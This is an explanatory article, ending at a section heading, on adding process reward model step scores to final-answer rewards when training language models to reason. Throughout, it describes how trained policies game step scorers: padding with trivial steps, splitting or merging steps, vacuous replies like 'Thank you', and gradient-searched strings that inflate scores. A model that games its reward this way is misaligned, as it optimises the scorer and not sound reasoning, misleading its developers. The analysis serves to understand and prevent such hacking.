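# Adding step-level rewards to final-answer rewards, and how language models exploit the step scorer

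## Final-answer rewards, step rewards and why they were combined

To train language models to reason, developers mainly use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known results or programming tasks with unit tests. The model writes out a solution, a program checks the final answer, and training makes solutions with right answers more likely. Because the reward depends only on the final answer, a solution with a false step gets the same reward as a sound one if both reach the right answer. One remedy is to add a second learned model, called a process reward model (PRM), that scores each step, so that the reward reflects the steps as well as the answer.

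Step rewards created a new problem because PRMs make mistakes, and a model trained against one can raise its score without reasoning any better. This is called reward hacking, and a common form here is padding, which means adding steps that are correct or harmless but do nothing to solve the problem. DeepSeek dropped step scorers when it built its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) find that PRMs have a clearer advantage in choosing among finished solutions than in reinforcement learning. Researchers still disagree about whether step scores can suppress flawed reasoning without encouraging models to exploit the scorer.

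### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the policy. For each problem, it randomly samples several complete solutions, or rollouts, which usually differ. A rule-based checker compares each final answer with the reference and returns the outcome reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then computes each rollout's advantage, which is how much better it did than some baseline, and uses it to adjust the model's weights. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives one form of this adjustment, which is proportional to the advantage multiplied by the direction of weight change that makes the sampled text more probable. The adjustment therefore makes the text more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

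The two algorithms that matter here, GRPO and PPO, differ mainly in the baseline they subtract from the reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, takes a group of rollouts of the same problem, subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem and two succeed. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) gets its rollout's advantage. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that GRPO therefore cannot separate good steps from bad ones within a rollout. It also points out that when all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem.

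Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is older and needs more memory because it trains a second network, the value function, which is usually about the size of the policy. The value function predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. In the simplest version, the advantage at a token is the return (the total reward from that point to the end of the rollout) minus this prediction. Tokens in one rollout can therefore have different advantages even when the only reward arrives at the end. However, the value function predicts reward, and the reward depends on the answer, so PPO doesn't systematically discourage a false statement that leaves the chance of a right answer unchanged.

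### Right answers from wrong steps

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example from a DeepMind model trained only on final answers. The problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems. A man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. How many masks does he use every two days? The model multiplies 3 by 2 and gets 6 masks a day. It then writes that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplies 6 by 2 and gets the correct answer, 12.

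This is a flawed-correct solution, meaning that the final answer is correct but at least one step is invalid. If it had been one of the two successes in the group of eight above, GRPO would have given both the claim about two days in a day and 3 × 2 = 6 an advantage of +1.73, making both more probable.

The error in the mask problem is in the wording and doesn't affect the arithmetic. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025) give a worse case in *Beyond Correctness*. Four coins should weigh 1, 2, 3 and 5 grams, but one is counterfeit and has the wrong weight. The task is to find it in the fewest weighings on a balance. The solution starts by weighing the 1- and 2-gram coins against the 3- and 5-gram coins. The two sides would not balance even if every coin were genuine, so the deductions that follow are unfounded. The solution still receives full reward because its final answer, "2", matches the reference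 answer.

Ye and colleagues put the incentive into a formula. Let *a* be the share of the policy's solutions with valid reasoning, and *e* the probability that an invalid solution reaches the right answer anyway. If valid solutions always end correctly and a right answer earns 1, the expected reward is about

a + e(1 − a).

The second term is reward for flawed-correct solutions. A few invented values show how it behaves:

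| Case | a | e | Expected reward | Flawed share of correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.64 | 6% |
| More valid reasoning | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.73 | 4% |
| Luckier invalid reasoning | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.73 | 18% |
| A hard problem | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 47% |

The second and third rows earn the same reward, so an outcome checker gives no reason to prefer either. Outcome rewards still favor valid reasoning overall, because with *e* fixed, the expected reward rises linearly with *a* and is highest when all the policy's reasoning is valid. The danger is that *e* can rise during training as the policy learns shortcuts and good guesses. A small rise in *e* adds reward in proportion to 1 − *a*, so the gain is largest on problems the policy seldom solves with valid reasoning.

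Ye and colleagues assume that *e* is small, which is reasonable when the answer is an unusual number but much less so for a yes-or-no question, where random guessing makes *e* 0.5. Uesato and colleagues regard mathematics as a comparatively safe domain for outcome rewards, since a wrong step there usually leads to a wrong answer. Even so, *e* is not negligible in mathematics. Using Anthropic's Claude as the judge, Ye and colleagues found flawed reasoning in about 26% of the solutions with correct answers that they sampled from one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model.

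### What a step scorer learns

A PRM is usually a language model with its output layer adapted for scoring. It takes the problem and the solution up to the end of some step, and outputs the step score, typically between 0 and 1. Standard training pushes that score towards 1 on steps labelled good and towards 0 on steps labelled bad.

Step-level rewards require a way to mark where one step ends and the next begins. Ye and colleagues start a new step at every line break. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, mention rules that detect steps, special separator tokens and strict output formats; in one of their sample solutions, each line opens with "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. There is no agreed definition of a step. Liu and colleagues describe some systems that merge neighbouring steps and another that divides steps according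 to the model's confidence. When simple marks such as line breaks separate the steps, the policy writes the boundaries and so determines how many scores a solution receives.

The labels come from two main sources, and the difference between them matters more than any detail of architecture.

The first source of step labels is human annotators. Uesato and colleagues showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to find the first step with a major mistake, meaning a step that states something incorrect or that the solver would have to undo before reaching the correct solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and everything after it as incorrect. The team discarded about a fifth of the data because some annotators agreed too little with the others and some problems were ambiguous. This left 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.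 Lightman and colleagues' far larger 2023 dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 human labels for steps in solutions to competition problems, with each step rated good, neutral or bad.

Such labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li, Shao and colleagues, 2023) replaced the annotators with sampling. A language model (the "completer") takes a solution up to a given step and finishes it eight times, and each final answer is checked. A soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the right answer; a hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. If three of the eight succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. This is called Monte Carlo labelling, and *Math-Shepherd* used it to label around 170,000 solutions to GSM8K problems and 270,000 to problems from MATH, a harder competition set, without human annotation.

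Eight samples give only a noisy estimate of how often a step leads to success. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) points out that repeating the procedure could give a different count, and that a scorer trained on the observed fraction as if it were exact may fit the noise. The hard labels that *Math-Shepherd* used to train its PRM are also lenient, because they mark a step "good" if at least one continuation succeeds. If only one continuation in ten succeeds from some step, the step still has a 57% chance (1 − 0.9⁸) of being labeled "good" when eight are sampled.

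More samples would reduce the noise in a step's label, but the label would still measure the chance of success rather than validity. *Math-Shepherd* defines the quality of a step as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". In the mask problem, once the solution contains the false claim about two days in a day and is about to multiply 6 by 2, almost any competent continuation will end at 12, so the false step gets a high label. Conversely, a valid first step gets 0 if the problem is too hard for the completer to finish. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes a PRM, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts future success. Monte Carlo labels train the PRM to act like a value model. Even a scorer that predicted these labels perfectly could leave many flawed-correct solutions unpunished.

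### The combined reward

The most direct way to use a PRM alongside the checker is blending, which adds weighted step scores to the outcome reward. For a solution with K steps the total is

R = w·C + α·(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_K) − β·log(π / π_ref).

C is the outcome reward and r₁ to r_K are the step rewards, which in the simplest case are the raw step scores. The weights w and α set how much each part counts. Gao and colleagues use an objective of this form with w fixed at 1. In the last term, π is the probability that the policy assigns to the solution, and π_ref is the probability under a frozen reference model, usually the policy before reinforcement learning. This term is a penalty that lowers the reward as the policy drifts from the reference model. PPO traditionally subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO puts it in the training loss.

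*DeepSeekMath* describes the KL penalty as the standard guard against over-optimizing a learned reward model, and both it and *Math-Shepherd* set the penalty's coefficient, β, to 0.04. Many later training setups with checkable answers have dropped the penalty, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. It matters more when the reward once again includes a learned scorer.

The intended effect can be seen by comparing two correct four-step solutions, with w set to 1, α set to 0.1 and the drift penalty ignored. In the first, every step scores 0.9, so the total reward is 1.36. In the second, one invalid step scores 0.1 and the others score 0.9, so the total is 1.28. The outcome reward alone would be the same for both. If every rollout in a GRPO group were correct, the outcome reward would produce no update, whereas the blended reward makes the first solution more likely and the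 second less likely.

In their comparison runs with blending, Ye and colleagues average the step scores over a solution instead of summing them. Each step can also keep its own reward. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO in which step scores, normalized across the group, replace the single final reward. Each token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores from its own step to the end, so a sound early step also receives credit or blame for the steps after it.

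### Two reasons for adding step rewards

Researchers have added step rewards for two reasons, which are easily confused. The first is faster learning. A single reward at the end of a long solution gives little information about which part helped, and *DeepSeekMath* used step scores because an outcome reward "may not be sufficient and efficient" on complex mathematics. Labels that estimate each step's chance of leading to a correct answer suit this purpose, and the natural test is final-answer accuracy. In an early success, *Math-Shepherd* reported that PPO with a reward at the end of each step brought Mistral-7B to 84.1% on GSM8K and 33.0% on MATH, compared with 81.8% and 31.3% for PPO with a learned scorer of whole solutions. The comparison does not include a rule-based checker, which is more accurate than a learned scorer wherever reference answers exist.

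The other reason for adding step rewards is to reduce flawed steps, including in solutions that already reach the correct answer. Accuracy is a poor test of this, because replacing a flawed solution that reaches the correct answer with a sound one leaves accuracy unchanged, so someone has to read the steps. Uesato and colleagues did this and reported two error rates: final-answer error, the share of problems with a wrong answer, and trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one incorrect step. They trained one model by reinforcement learning on final answers and another to imitate human-written solutions. The two models had similar final-answer error, at 23.5% and 22.3% respectively, but their trace error was 19.8% and 11.4%.

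The imitating model was trained without a PRM, so the result does not show that step rewards work. The trace error rates are also rough. They were 7.9% for the first model and 4.8% for the second if both annotators had to find a mistake, but 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough. Even so, two training methods can have almost the same accuracy but differ in how often their correct answers rely on bad steps.

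## What the arithmetic of combined rewards makes optimal

Reinforcement learning pushes a policy toward the solutions that earn the most reward, so we can predict a good deal about what training will encourage from the reward formula alone. When the formula includes step scores, much depends on the aggregation rule, which combines the scores of a solution's steps, usually by taking their sum, mean or minimum. Each of these rules can favor something other than sound reasoning, even when the PRM scores most steps sensibly.

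Four invented solutions to one problem illustrate this. The sound solution has four valid steps. The flawed-correct solution reaches the same correct answer and differs only in its third step, which is invalid. The PRM rightly scores that step at 0.3. The padded solution adds six trivial steps to the flawed-correct one, each scoring 0.95. The vacuous solution is a single line, such as "Let us consider the problem carefully", which contains no mistakes but gives no answer.

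| Solution | Step scores | Final answer | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 | right | 3.5 | 0.875 | 0.8 |
| Flawed-correct | 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 | right | 2.9 | 0.725 | 0.3 |
| Flawed-correct, padded | the same, then six of 0.95 | right | 8.6 | 0.86 | 0.3 |
| Vacuous line | 0.95 | none | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The sound solution does not rank first in any of the last three columns. Adding an outcome reward helps against the vacuous line, which receives no outcome reward, but it does not solve every problem in the table.

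### Sums and length

Gao and colleagues gave a right answer a weight of 5 and step scores a weight of 1. With those weights, the sound solution gets a total reward of 8.5 and the padded one 13.6. The six padding steps add 5.7, more than the 5 for a right answer, so the padded solution would outscore the sound one even with a wrong answer (8.6). A larger outcome weight only raises the number of padding steps needed to outweigh a right answer, which is 53 at a weight of 50.

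Step scores are usually positive, so even low-scoring padding adds to the total reward. In one sample from a training run by Gao and colleagues, the PRM gave 0.13 to a step that read "Step nothing". Thirty-nine such steps are worth more than a right answer, and the solution's return reached 146.42.

Subtracting a constant for each step cannot remove the incentive to pad without also penalizing real steps that score lower than the padding. If the constant is 0.1, a padding step still adds 0.85 to the reward. If it is 1, padding no longer increases the reward, but neither does any other step. The sound solution's step total falls to −0.5 and the vacuous line's to −0.05.

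Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that summing step rewards is the main cause of reward hacking with PRMs. They point out that the range of possible returns grows with the number of steps, and that summation can favor planning steps over solving steps. In their example, a rollout has three planning steps followed by six solving steps, some of them wrong. Under the sum, the first planning step has an advantage of +2.54, while all six solving steps have negative advantages. Training on rollouts like this makes planning more likely and solving less likely, so the policy can end up planning without solving anything.

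The problem also arises outside PRMs. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that repeated per-step bonuses can favor longer episodes or delayed endings in any task that terminates. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a parallel case in clinical consultation, where the reward summed the items of a grading rubric. Training raised coverage, which the rubric measured, by five points, but appropriateness, which the researchers judged on criteria withheld from training, fell by twenty-eight points, to less than half its starting level.

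### Means and dilution

Taking the mean removes the reward for length as such, but good steps can then dilute a bad one. Six padding steps raise the flawed solution's mean from 0.725 to 0.86, just below the sound solution's 0.875, and nine would raise it above that. A policy can pad sound solutions too, but the gap between the sound and flawed solutions, which is the penalty for the flaw, still shrinks from 0.15 when both have four steps to 0.06 when both have ten.

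In *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on multiple-choice medical questions, using a medical PRM and no reference answers. They compared using the mean step score as the reward with using the minimum, under otherwise identical conditions. With the mean, the reward approached its ceiling of 1.0, but accuracy ended 0.9 points below the untrained model's. With the minimum, accuracy rose by 8.5 points and the reward leveled off at about 0.73 to 0.75. Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to dilution. The comparison is good evidence that the aggregation rule mattered, but a gap between reward and accuracy does not by itself show that padding was the cause.

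Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, saw the extra steps directly. Their PRM marks each step correct or incorrect and then gives a verdict on the whole solution. One of their rewards was

0.4 · (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 · verdict.

The policy learned to split simple operations into many small steps. If one step in four is wrong, the fraction of correct steps is 0.75. Splitting the three correct steps into nine raises it to 0.9 without fixing the mistake. This reward gave the lowest accuracy of the four formulas the team tried.

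Another of their formulas had the opposite effect. It gave each step +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps in the solution, so a single correct step earned 1, while each of ten correct steps earned 0.1. The policy learned to put entire solutions into one step. Because the policy controls where its steps begin and end, a formula that depends on the number of steps can reward changes in formatting alone.

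### The minimum and saying little

Using the minimum step score prevents dilution, because adding good steps cannot raise the lowest score. Padding leaves the flawed solution's score at 0.3, and only a better third step can raise it.

Cheng and colleagues turn this into a rule for assigning credit to individual steps, in a method they call PURE. Let *m* be the position of the lowest-scoring step. The return from step k is then

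G_k = min(s_k, …, s_K) if k ≤ m, and 0 if k > m,

where s_k is the score of step k and K is the number of steps. In the flawed solution, the first three steps each have a return of 0.3 and the fourth has 0. The first two share the low return because they led to the bad step. The fourth gets nothing, since steps after the worst one do not affect the minimum.

To avoid rewriting the training code, PURE approximates this rule by reweighting the step scores and then summing them as usual:

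s*_k = s_k · exp(−s_k / T) / Σ_j exp(−s_j / T).

The weights add up to 1 and are largest for the lowest scores. As the temperature T approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst step and the sum approaches the minimum score. Cheng and colleagues set T to 0.1. At that value, the flawed step has 98.8% of the weight, and the flawed solution's total is 0.306 instead of 0.3. Six padding steps raise it only to 0.312. Padding can still dilute the flawed step, but it would take about 565 such steps to reach 0.6.

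The minimum has a different weakness. Further steps can lower it but never raise it, so the safest way to keep it high is to write very little. In the last row of the table, the vacuous line scores 0.95 because it contains nothing wrong. PRM errors strengthen the incentive to write little. If a PRM mistakenly gives a low score to one valid step in twenty, a sound four-step solution avoids such errors 81% of the time, but a sound twenty-step solution avoids them only 36% of the time.

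Cheng and colleagues ran into this when they trained on step scores alone. The policy eventually produced irrelevant replies such as "Thank you" or nothing at all, and the PRM, which reads from left to right, scored these highly even though no solution followed. They also tried a different baseline, which subtracted the average reward per step from every step. Of two solutions with equal step totals, the one with more steps lost more, so solutions shrank to a single enormous step. Fan and colleagues guard against missing answers by setting the reward to zero if a program cannot extract an answer from the solution.

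An outcome reward protects better against this, but how well depends on how often the policy can solve the problem. Suppose the weights are again 5 and 1, and the policy's serious attempts at a hard problem have a minimum score of 0.3 and a probability *p* of ending in the right answer. An attempt then earns 5*p* + 0.3 on average, while the vacuous line earns 0.95, so attempting the problem earns more only if *p* is above 0.13.

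The minimum also depends only on the lowest-scoring step. If the fourth step of the flawed solution scored 0.3 too, the reward would be the same, and repairing only one of the two steps would not raise it.

### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues kept the sum but changed the scores that go into it. Their first method, Clip, replaces each score with

r_k = min(s_k − η, 0),

where η is a threshold. A step that scores above the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it earns a penalty. With η at 0.9, the sound solution's step rewards add up to −0.1, those of the flawed solution to −0.7 with or without padding, and the vacuous line's to 0.

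Padding no longer increases the reward, and the sound solution still ranks above the flawed one. But because no step can receive a positive reward, Clip, like the minimum, favors solutions with little content. Clip also adds up penalties, so a second flaw lowers the reward further, as does every valid step that the PRM scores below the threshold. A long solution to a hard problem can therefore accumulate a large penalty.

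The second method, Delta, uses differences between adjacent scores:

r_k = s_k − s_{k+1} for k < K − 1,
r_{K−1} = s_{K−1},
r_K = 0.

The last step earns no step reward because the outcome reward follows it immediately. Added up over the whole solution, the intermediate scores cancel:

(s₁ − s₂) + (s₂ − s₃) + … + (s_{K−2} − s_{K−1}) + s_{K−1} = s₁.

The total is therefore the first step's score plus the outcome reward, however long the solution is. The same terms cancel when the sum starts at a later step k, so the return from any step except the last is that step's own score, s_k, plus the outcome reward.

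The sound and flawed solutions have the same total under Delta, because both begin with a step that scores 0.9. But the return from step 3, leaving out the outcome reward, is 0.9 in the sound solution and 0.3 in the flawed one. Both results hold because each difference depends on the next step as well as the current one. The step rewards are 0.1, −0.1, 0.9 and 0 in the sound solution and 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0 in the flawed one. The bad third step lowers the return from step 3 by 0.6 but raises the reward for step 2 by the same amount.

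PPO updates the tokens of a step using only the rewards from that step onward. This is normally harmless because later text cannot change earlier rewards. Under Delta it can, so the step-by-step update does not follow the gradient of the total reward. In the policy gradient that Gao and colleagues derive, each step is weighted by its own score plus the outcome reward. Training therefore discourages the flawed third step even though the total reward is the same with or without it. If an algorithm used only the total, as the simplest form of GRPO does, Delta would contribute only the first step's score.

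Delta limits the gain from padding but doesn't eliminate it. If a trivial step scoring 0.95 and a substantive one scoring 0.8 lead to the same answer equally often, the trivial step has the higher return, so the update favors it. Gao and colleagues also applied Clip first and Delta second, and this combination had the best greedy accuracy in their comparison of reward formulas. With it, a trivial step has no advantage over a substantive one as long as both score above the threshold.

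### Rewards that leave the optimum unchanged

Rewards added to help an agent learn can change which behavior is optimal, a problem older than language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. It learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around the starting point, collecting reward on the part of each lap that approached the goal.

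Extra rewards that guide learning in this way are called reward shaping. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), reduce the bicycle problem to a few positions in a row, where reaching the goal at the end earns 100 and every other move earns −1. Suppose a designer adds 3 to each move toward the goal. A forward move is now worth +2 and a backward move −1, so going forward and back earns 1. The agent can repeat this forever and earn more than it would by reaching the goal. The equivalent for a language model is padding its solution with trivial steps.

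The standard remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer assigns a number Φ, called the potential, to every state, and pays the agent for the change in potential:

F(s, s′) = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

Here s is the current state, s′ is the next one, and γ is a discount factor that reduces the value of later rewards. In Klassen's example the potentials of the four positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9. Moving forward still earns an extra 3, but moving back now loses an extra 3, so a lap loses 2, as it did without shaping.

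Ng and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping never changes which policies are optimal. Their proof uses the value of an action, which is the total reward the agent can expect after taking it. Shaping lowers the value of every action in state s by Φ(s), so the ranking of those actions stays the same. The same reduction applies under any policy, so a policy that is nearly optimal under the shaped reward is also nearly optimal under the original one. Conversely, they proved that without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless it only rescales the original reward.

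For a language model, the state is the problem plus the text so far. Training on mathematics usually involves no discounting, so the changes in potential over a whole solution add up to the final potential minus the starting potential. The starting potential is the same for every solution to a problem, so of the two, only the final potential can affect how solutions rank. The undiscounted version of the theorem therefore requires the final potential to be zero. *HarnessMDP* (2026) proves the corresponding result for fixed-length episodes, where the expected shaped reward equals the expected original reward minus a constant that does not depend on the policy.

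The condition on the final potential is easy to miss. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) trains with GRPO and uses a learned score of the model's thinking as the potential. The differences between successive potentials add up to the score of the finished solution, which varies between solutions. Adding this total to the reward can therefore change which solution is best, although the paper presents an invariance theorem for its method.

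Delta is also close to potential-based shaping. If the potential is the negative of the step score, and zero at the start and the end, the shaping rewards are −s₁, s₁ − s₂, s₂ − s₃ and so on, which add up to zero. Delta omits the first of these rewards, so the first step's score remains in the total. It also gives each of the others one step earlier, so the return from a step includes that step's own score.

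A good potential can make learning much faster. Klassen notes that the ideal potential is the optimal value function, which gives the total reward an optimal policy would collect from each state. Monte Carlo labels estimate a similar quantity. If the soft label rises from 0.375 before a step to 0.75 after it, the step earns the difference, 0.375, immediately rather than after the final answer.

### Forbes and colleagues' two corrections

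In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to combining a PRM with an answer checker. They adapt two earlier methods that convert almost any shaping reward into one that preserves the optimum.

The first, Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), subtracts the solution's mean step score from each of its step scores. The flawed solution's mean is 0.725, so its step rewards become 0.175, 0.075, −0.425 and 0.175. Deviations from a mean always add up to zero, so every solution's total reward equals its outcome reward, and padding or shortening the solution cannot change that total.

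In the simplest form of GRPO, where only the total counts, the step scores then have no effect. They matter only if the algorithm uses returns from intermediate steps, and the theorem gives less protection in that case than it seems to. Excluding the outcome reward, the return from the fourth step of the flawed solution is 0.175 without padding and 0.58 with it, because padding raises the mean that GRM subtracts from the earlier steps. An update that credits each step with the rewards that follow it could therefore still favor padding, even though the total is fixed.

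The second method, Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS), adjusts the step rewards according to whether the final answer is right. If it is right, ADOPS raises the step rewards where necessary until their total matches the best the policy has obtained from the same point. If it is wrong, ADOPS lowers them where necessary to keep the solution's overall total below that of a right one. If the padded solution's 8.6 is the best step total for the problem, ADOPS would raise the step totals of the sound and flawed solutions to 8.6 as well. A wrong solution could come close to the overall total of these three but never reach it.

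Forbes and colleagues tested both methods on the VersaPRM dataset, which holds about 84,000 solutions to 5,750 questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice benchmark. Each step is labeled +1 or −1, and each solution is marked by whether its final answer is correct. For each question, they added each solution's step labels to its outcome reward and found the solution with the highest total. A false positive is a solution with a wrong answer that comes first or ties for first, and a false negative is a solution with a right answer that does neither.

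| Step reward | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

These are shares of all solutions, of which 52.2% had correct answers, so with the original labels about 86% of the correct solutions ranked below some other solution to the same question. Delta almost eliminates this misranking but produces more false positives, likely because of ties. Under Delta, the step labels contribute only the first step's +1 or −1, so when every answer to a question is wrong, all the solutions with a good first step tie for first place.

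The audit shows that the original rewards would favor some wrong solutions over right ones, and that GRM and ADOPS remove this incentive from the totals in a fixed dataset, as the theory predicts. Because the audit involved no training run, it does not show how much hacking a policy would learn, or whether either correction would make training more accurate or faster. The error rates also depend on the reward weights. The ADOPS formula sets the reward for a right answer at 1, the same as one good step label, whereas Gao and colleagues set it at five times the maximum step score.

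### Preserving the optimum or penalizing flaws

The audit counts a correct solution as a false negative whenever it ranks below another correct solution, whatever the reason. This means it counts an error when a reward ranks a correct solution with flawed reasoning below one with sound reasoning, even though step rewards should produce that ranking if their purpose is to reduce flawed reasoning.

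Forbes and colleagues do not discuss this conflict, but it follows from the definition of an unchanged optimum. Suppose two solutions reach the correct answer to the same problem, one through sound reasoning and one through flawed reasoning. Both earn the maximum outcome reward, so both are optimal. A shaping term that preserves the set of optimal solutions must keep their totals equal, because a higher total for the sound solution would make the flawed one suboptimal. A reward that provably preserves the outcome optimum therefore cannot steer the policy toward sound correct solutions over flawed ones once the policy has reached that optimum.

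Such a reward can still speed up learning, the first of the two reasons for adding step scores. It may also affect which of several equally good solutions the policy settles on, since that depends on the path training takes. But the proof does not guarantee that the policy will settle on the sound one, and this kind of shaping cannot by itself achieve the second aim, reducing flawed steps in correct solutions.

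The total rewards of the example solutions show the trade-off. The outcome weight is again 5, the step weight is 1, and Clip's threshold is 0.9. The last row adds a one-line solution that states only the right answer and gets a PRM score of 0.95.

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum | Clip | Delta | GRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 8.5 | 5.875 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 5.9 | 5 |
| Flawed-correct | 7.9 | 5.725 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 5 |
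| Flawed-correct, padded | 13.6 | 5.86 | 5.3 | 4.3 | 5.9 | 5 |
| Vacuous line | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare right answer | 5.95 | 5.95 | 5.95 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

GRM gives every correct solution the same total. The mean, the minimum and Clip all score the sound solution higher than the flawed one, and this changes the optimum in each case.

A reward can penalize flaws and still provide a weaker guarantee, that no finished solution with a wrong answer outranks one with a right answer. Adding the mean or minimum step score does this when a right answer is worth 5, because both stay between 0 and 1 when the step scores do. The step scores then only decide the order among correct solutions and among incorrect ones. Clip lacks this guarantee because its penalties add up. At a threshold of 0.9, six steps that score near zero subtract more than a right answer adds.

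Even then, training can reinforce a flawed solution that ranks below a sound one. In a GRPO group of the first four solutions in the table, the minimum gives the sound solution an advantage of +0.74 and the flawed-correct one +0.49. Training makes both more likely, because the vacuous line pulls the group's average below the flawed solution's reward. The flawed solution's advantage turns negative only when the group contains enough better solutions, for instance when every rollout has the right answer and most are sound.

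The bare right answer outranks the sound solution under the mean, the minimum and Clip, so a policy that can find the answer without writing out its reasoning earns the most reward by leaving the reasoning out. Its output would then contain no flawed steps, but also no reasoning to check. Whether the sound solution or the bare answer is optimal depends on the score the PRM gives to a line with no derivation.

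## Stress tests of step scorers without an outcome reward

The examples above assume a PRM that scores most steps sensibly. To find out how real scorers behave, researchers test them without the answer checker. They edit solutions and see how the score changes, search for text that raises it, or train a policy with step scores as the only reward.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) did all three with open mathematics PRMs from two families. For Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, they used the minimum step score as the solution's score, because that model is designed to find the first wrong step. For the Skywork-o1-Open-PRM models (1.5 and 7 billion parameters), they used the last step's score, because those models estimate the chance of eventual success after each step.

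### Edited solutions

The team started from ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which human annotators marked the first error, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o make eight kinds of edit. Four change only the presentation and should leave the score alone. The other four break the reasoning or its fit with the question and should lower the score sharply. GPT-4o also checked the edits, and the researchers reviewed by hand those that moved a score by more than 0.5. The average changes were:

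| Edit | Qwen 7B | Skywork 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Longer wording | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Shorter wording | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reordering within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Question swapped for an unrelated one | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Numbers in the question changed | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| False assumption inserted | −0.78 | −0.15 |

Changes in presentation barely affected either scorer's scores. When the question was swapped for another, Tiwari and colleagues report that the Qwen scorer largely failed to detect the mismatch, while the Skywork scorer reliably lowered the solution's score, most often by about 0.8. Their averages do not fit that description of Skywork, whose scores fell by only 0.20, less than Qwen's. The evidence about Qwen is more consistent. Many solutions kept nearly their original Qwen score after a swap, and deleting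 the question lowered the score by only 0.07, so a large part of the score evidently does not depend on the question.

The inserted assumptions produced a different pattern. In one example, a solution about remainders on division by 20 was changed to assume, without support, that two numbers, a and b, are both greater than 20. The Qwen scorer lowered the scores of many such solutions by almost a full point but barely changed others. Skywork's scores fell by only 0.15 on average. That is less puzzling, because Skywork estimates the chance of reaching a right answer, and an unfounded assumption doesn't reduce that chance if later steps never use it, but it is still a failure for a reward meant to suppress flawed steps.

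Lengthening the wording within a step is a milder test than adding steps. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) inserted redundant restatements and checks into solutions without changing their answers, which raised the same Qwen scorer's rating by more than a tenth in 47.6% of cases. Shihab and Afrin (2026) ran a harsher test in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*. They took correct solutions to GSM8K problems, made the final answer wrong, and searched over five types and five sizes of edit for versions that scored higher than the correct original. When solutions were scored by the mean of their step scores, padding produced 44 such exploits of the Qwen scorer, the largest of which raised the score by 0.294. When they were scored by the minimum, padding produced one. The dilution that the arithmetic predicts therefore occurs in a widely used scorer, but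 its size varies between scorers. The largest gain on a PRM from another group, RLHFlow, was 0.005.

Tiwari and colleagues also used the scorers' gradients to search for 100-token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. They fitted each string to eight solutions and tested it on eight others. The 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork scorer's mean score on the test solutions rose from 0.305 to 0.924, with strings made up largely of formatting marks and connectives such as "Therefore". The 7-billion-parameter version's mean rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and Qwen's fell from 0.287 to 0.245. These results indicate how far a score can be raised, but the samples are tiny and a policy in training has no access to the scorer's gradients, so they don't show how much training would raise it.

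### Policies trained on step scores alone

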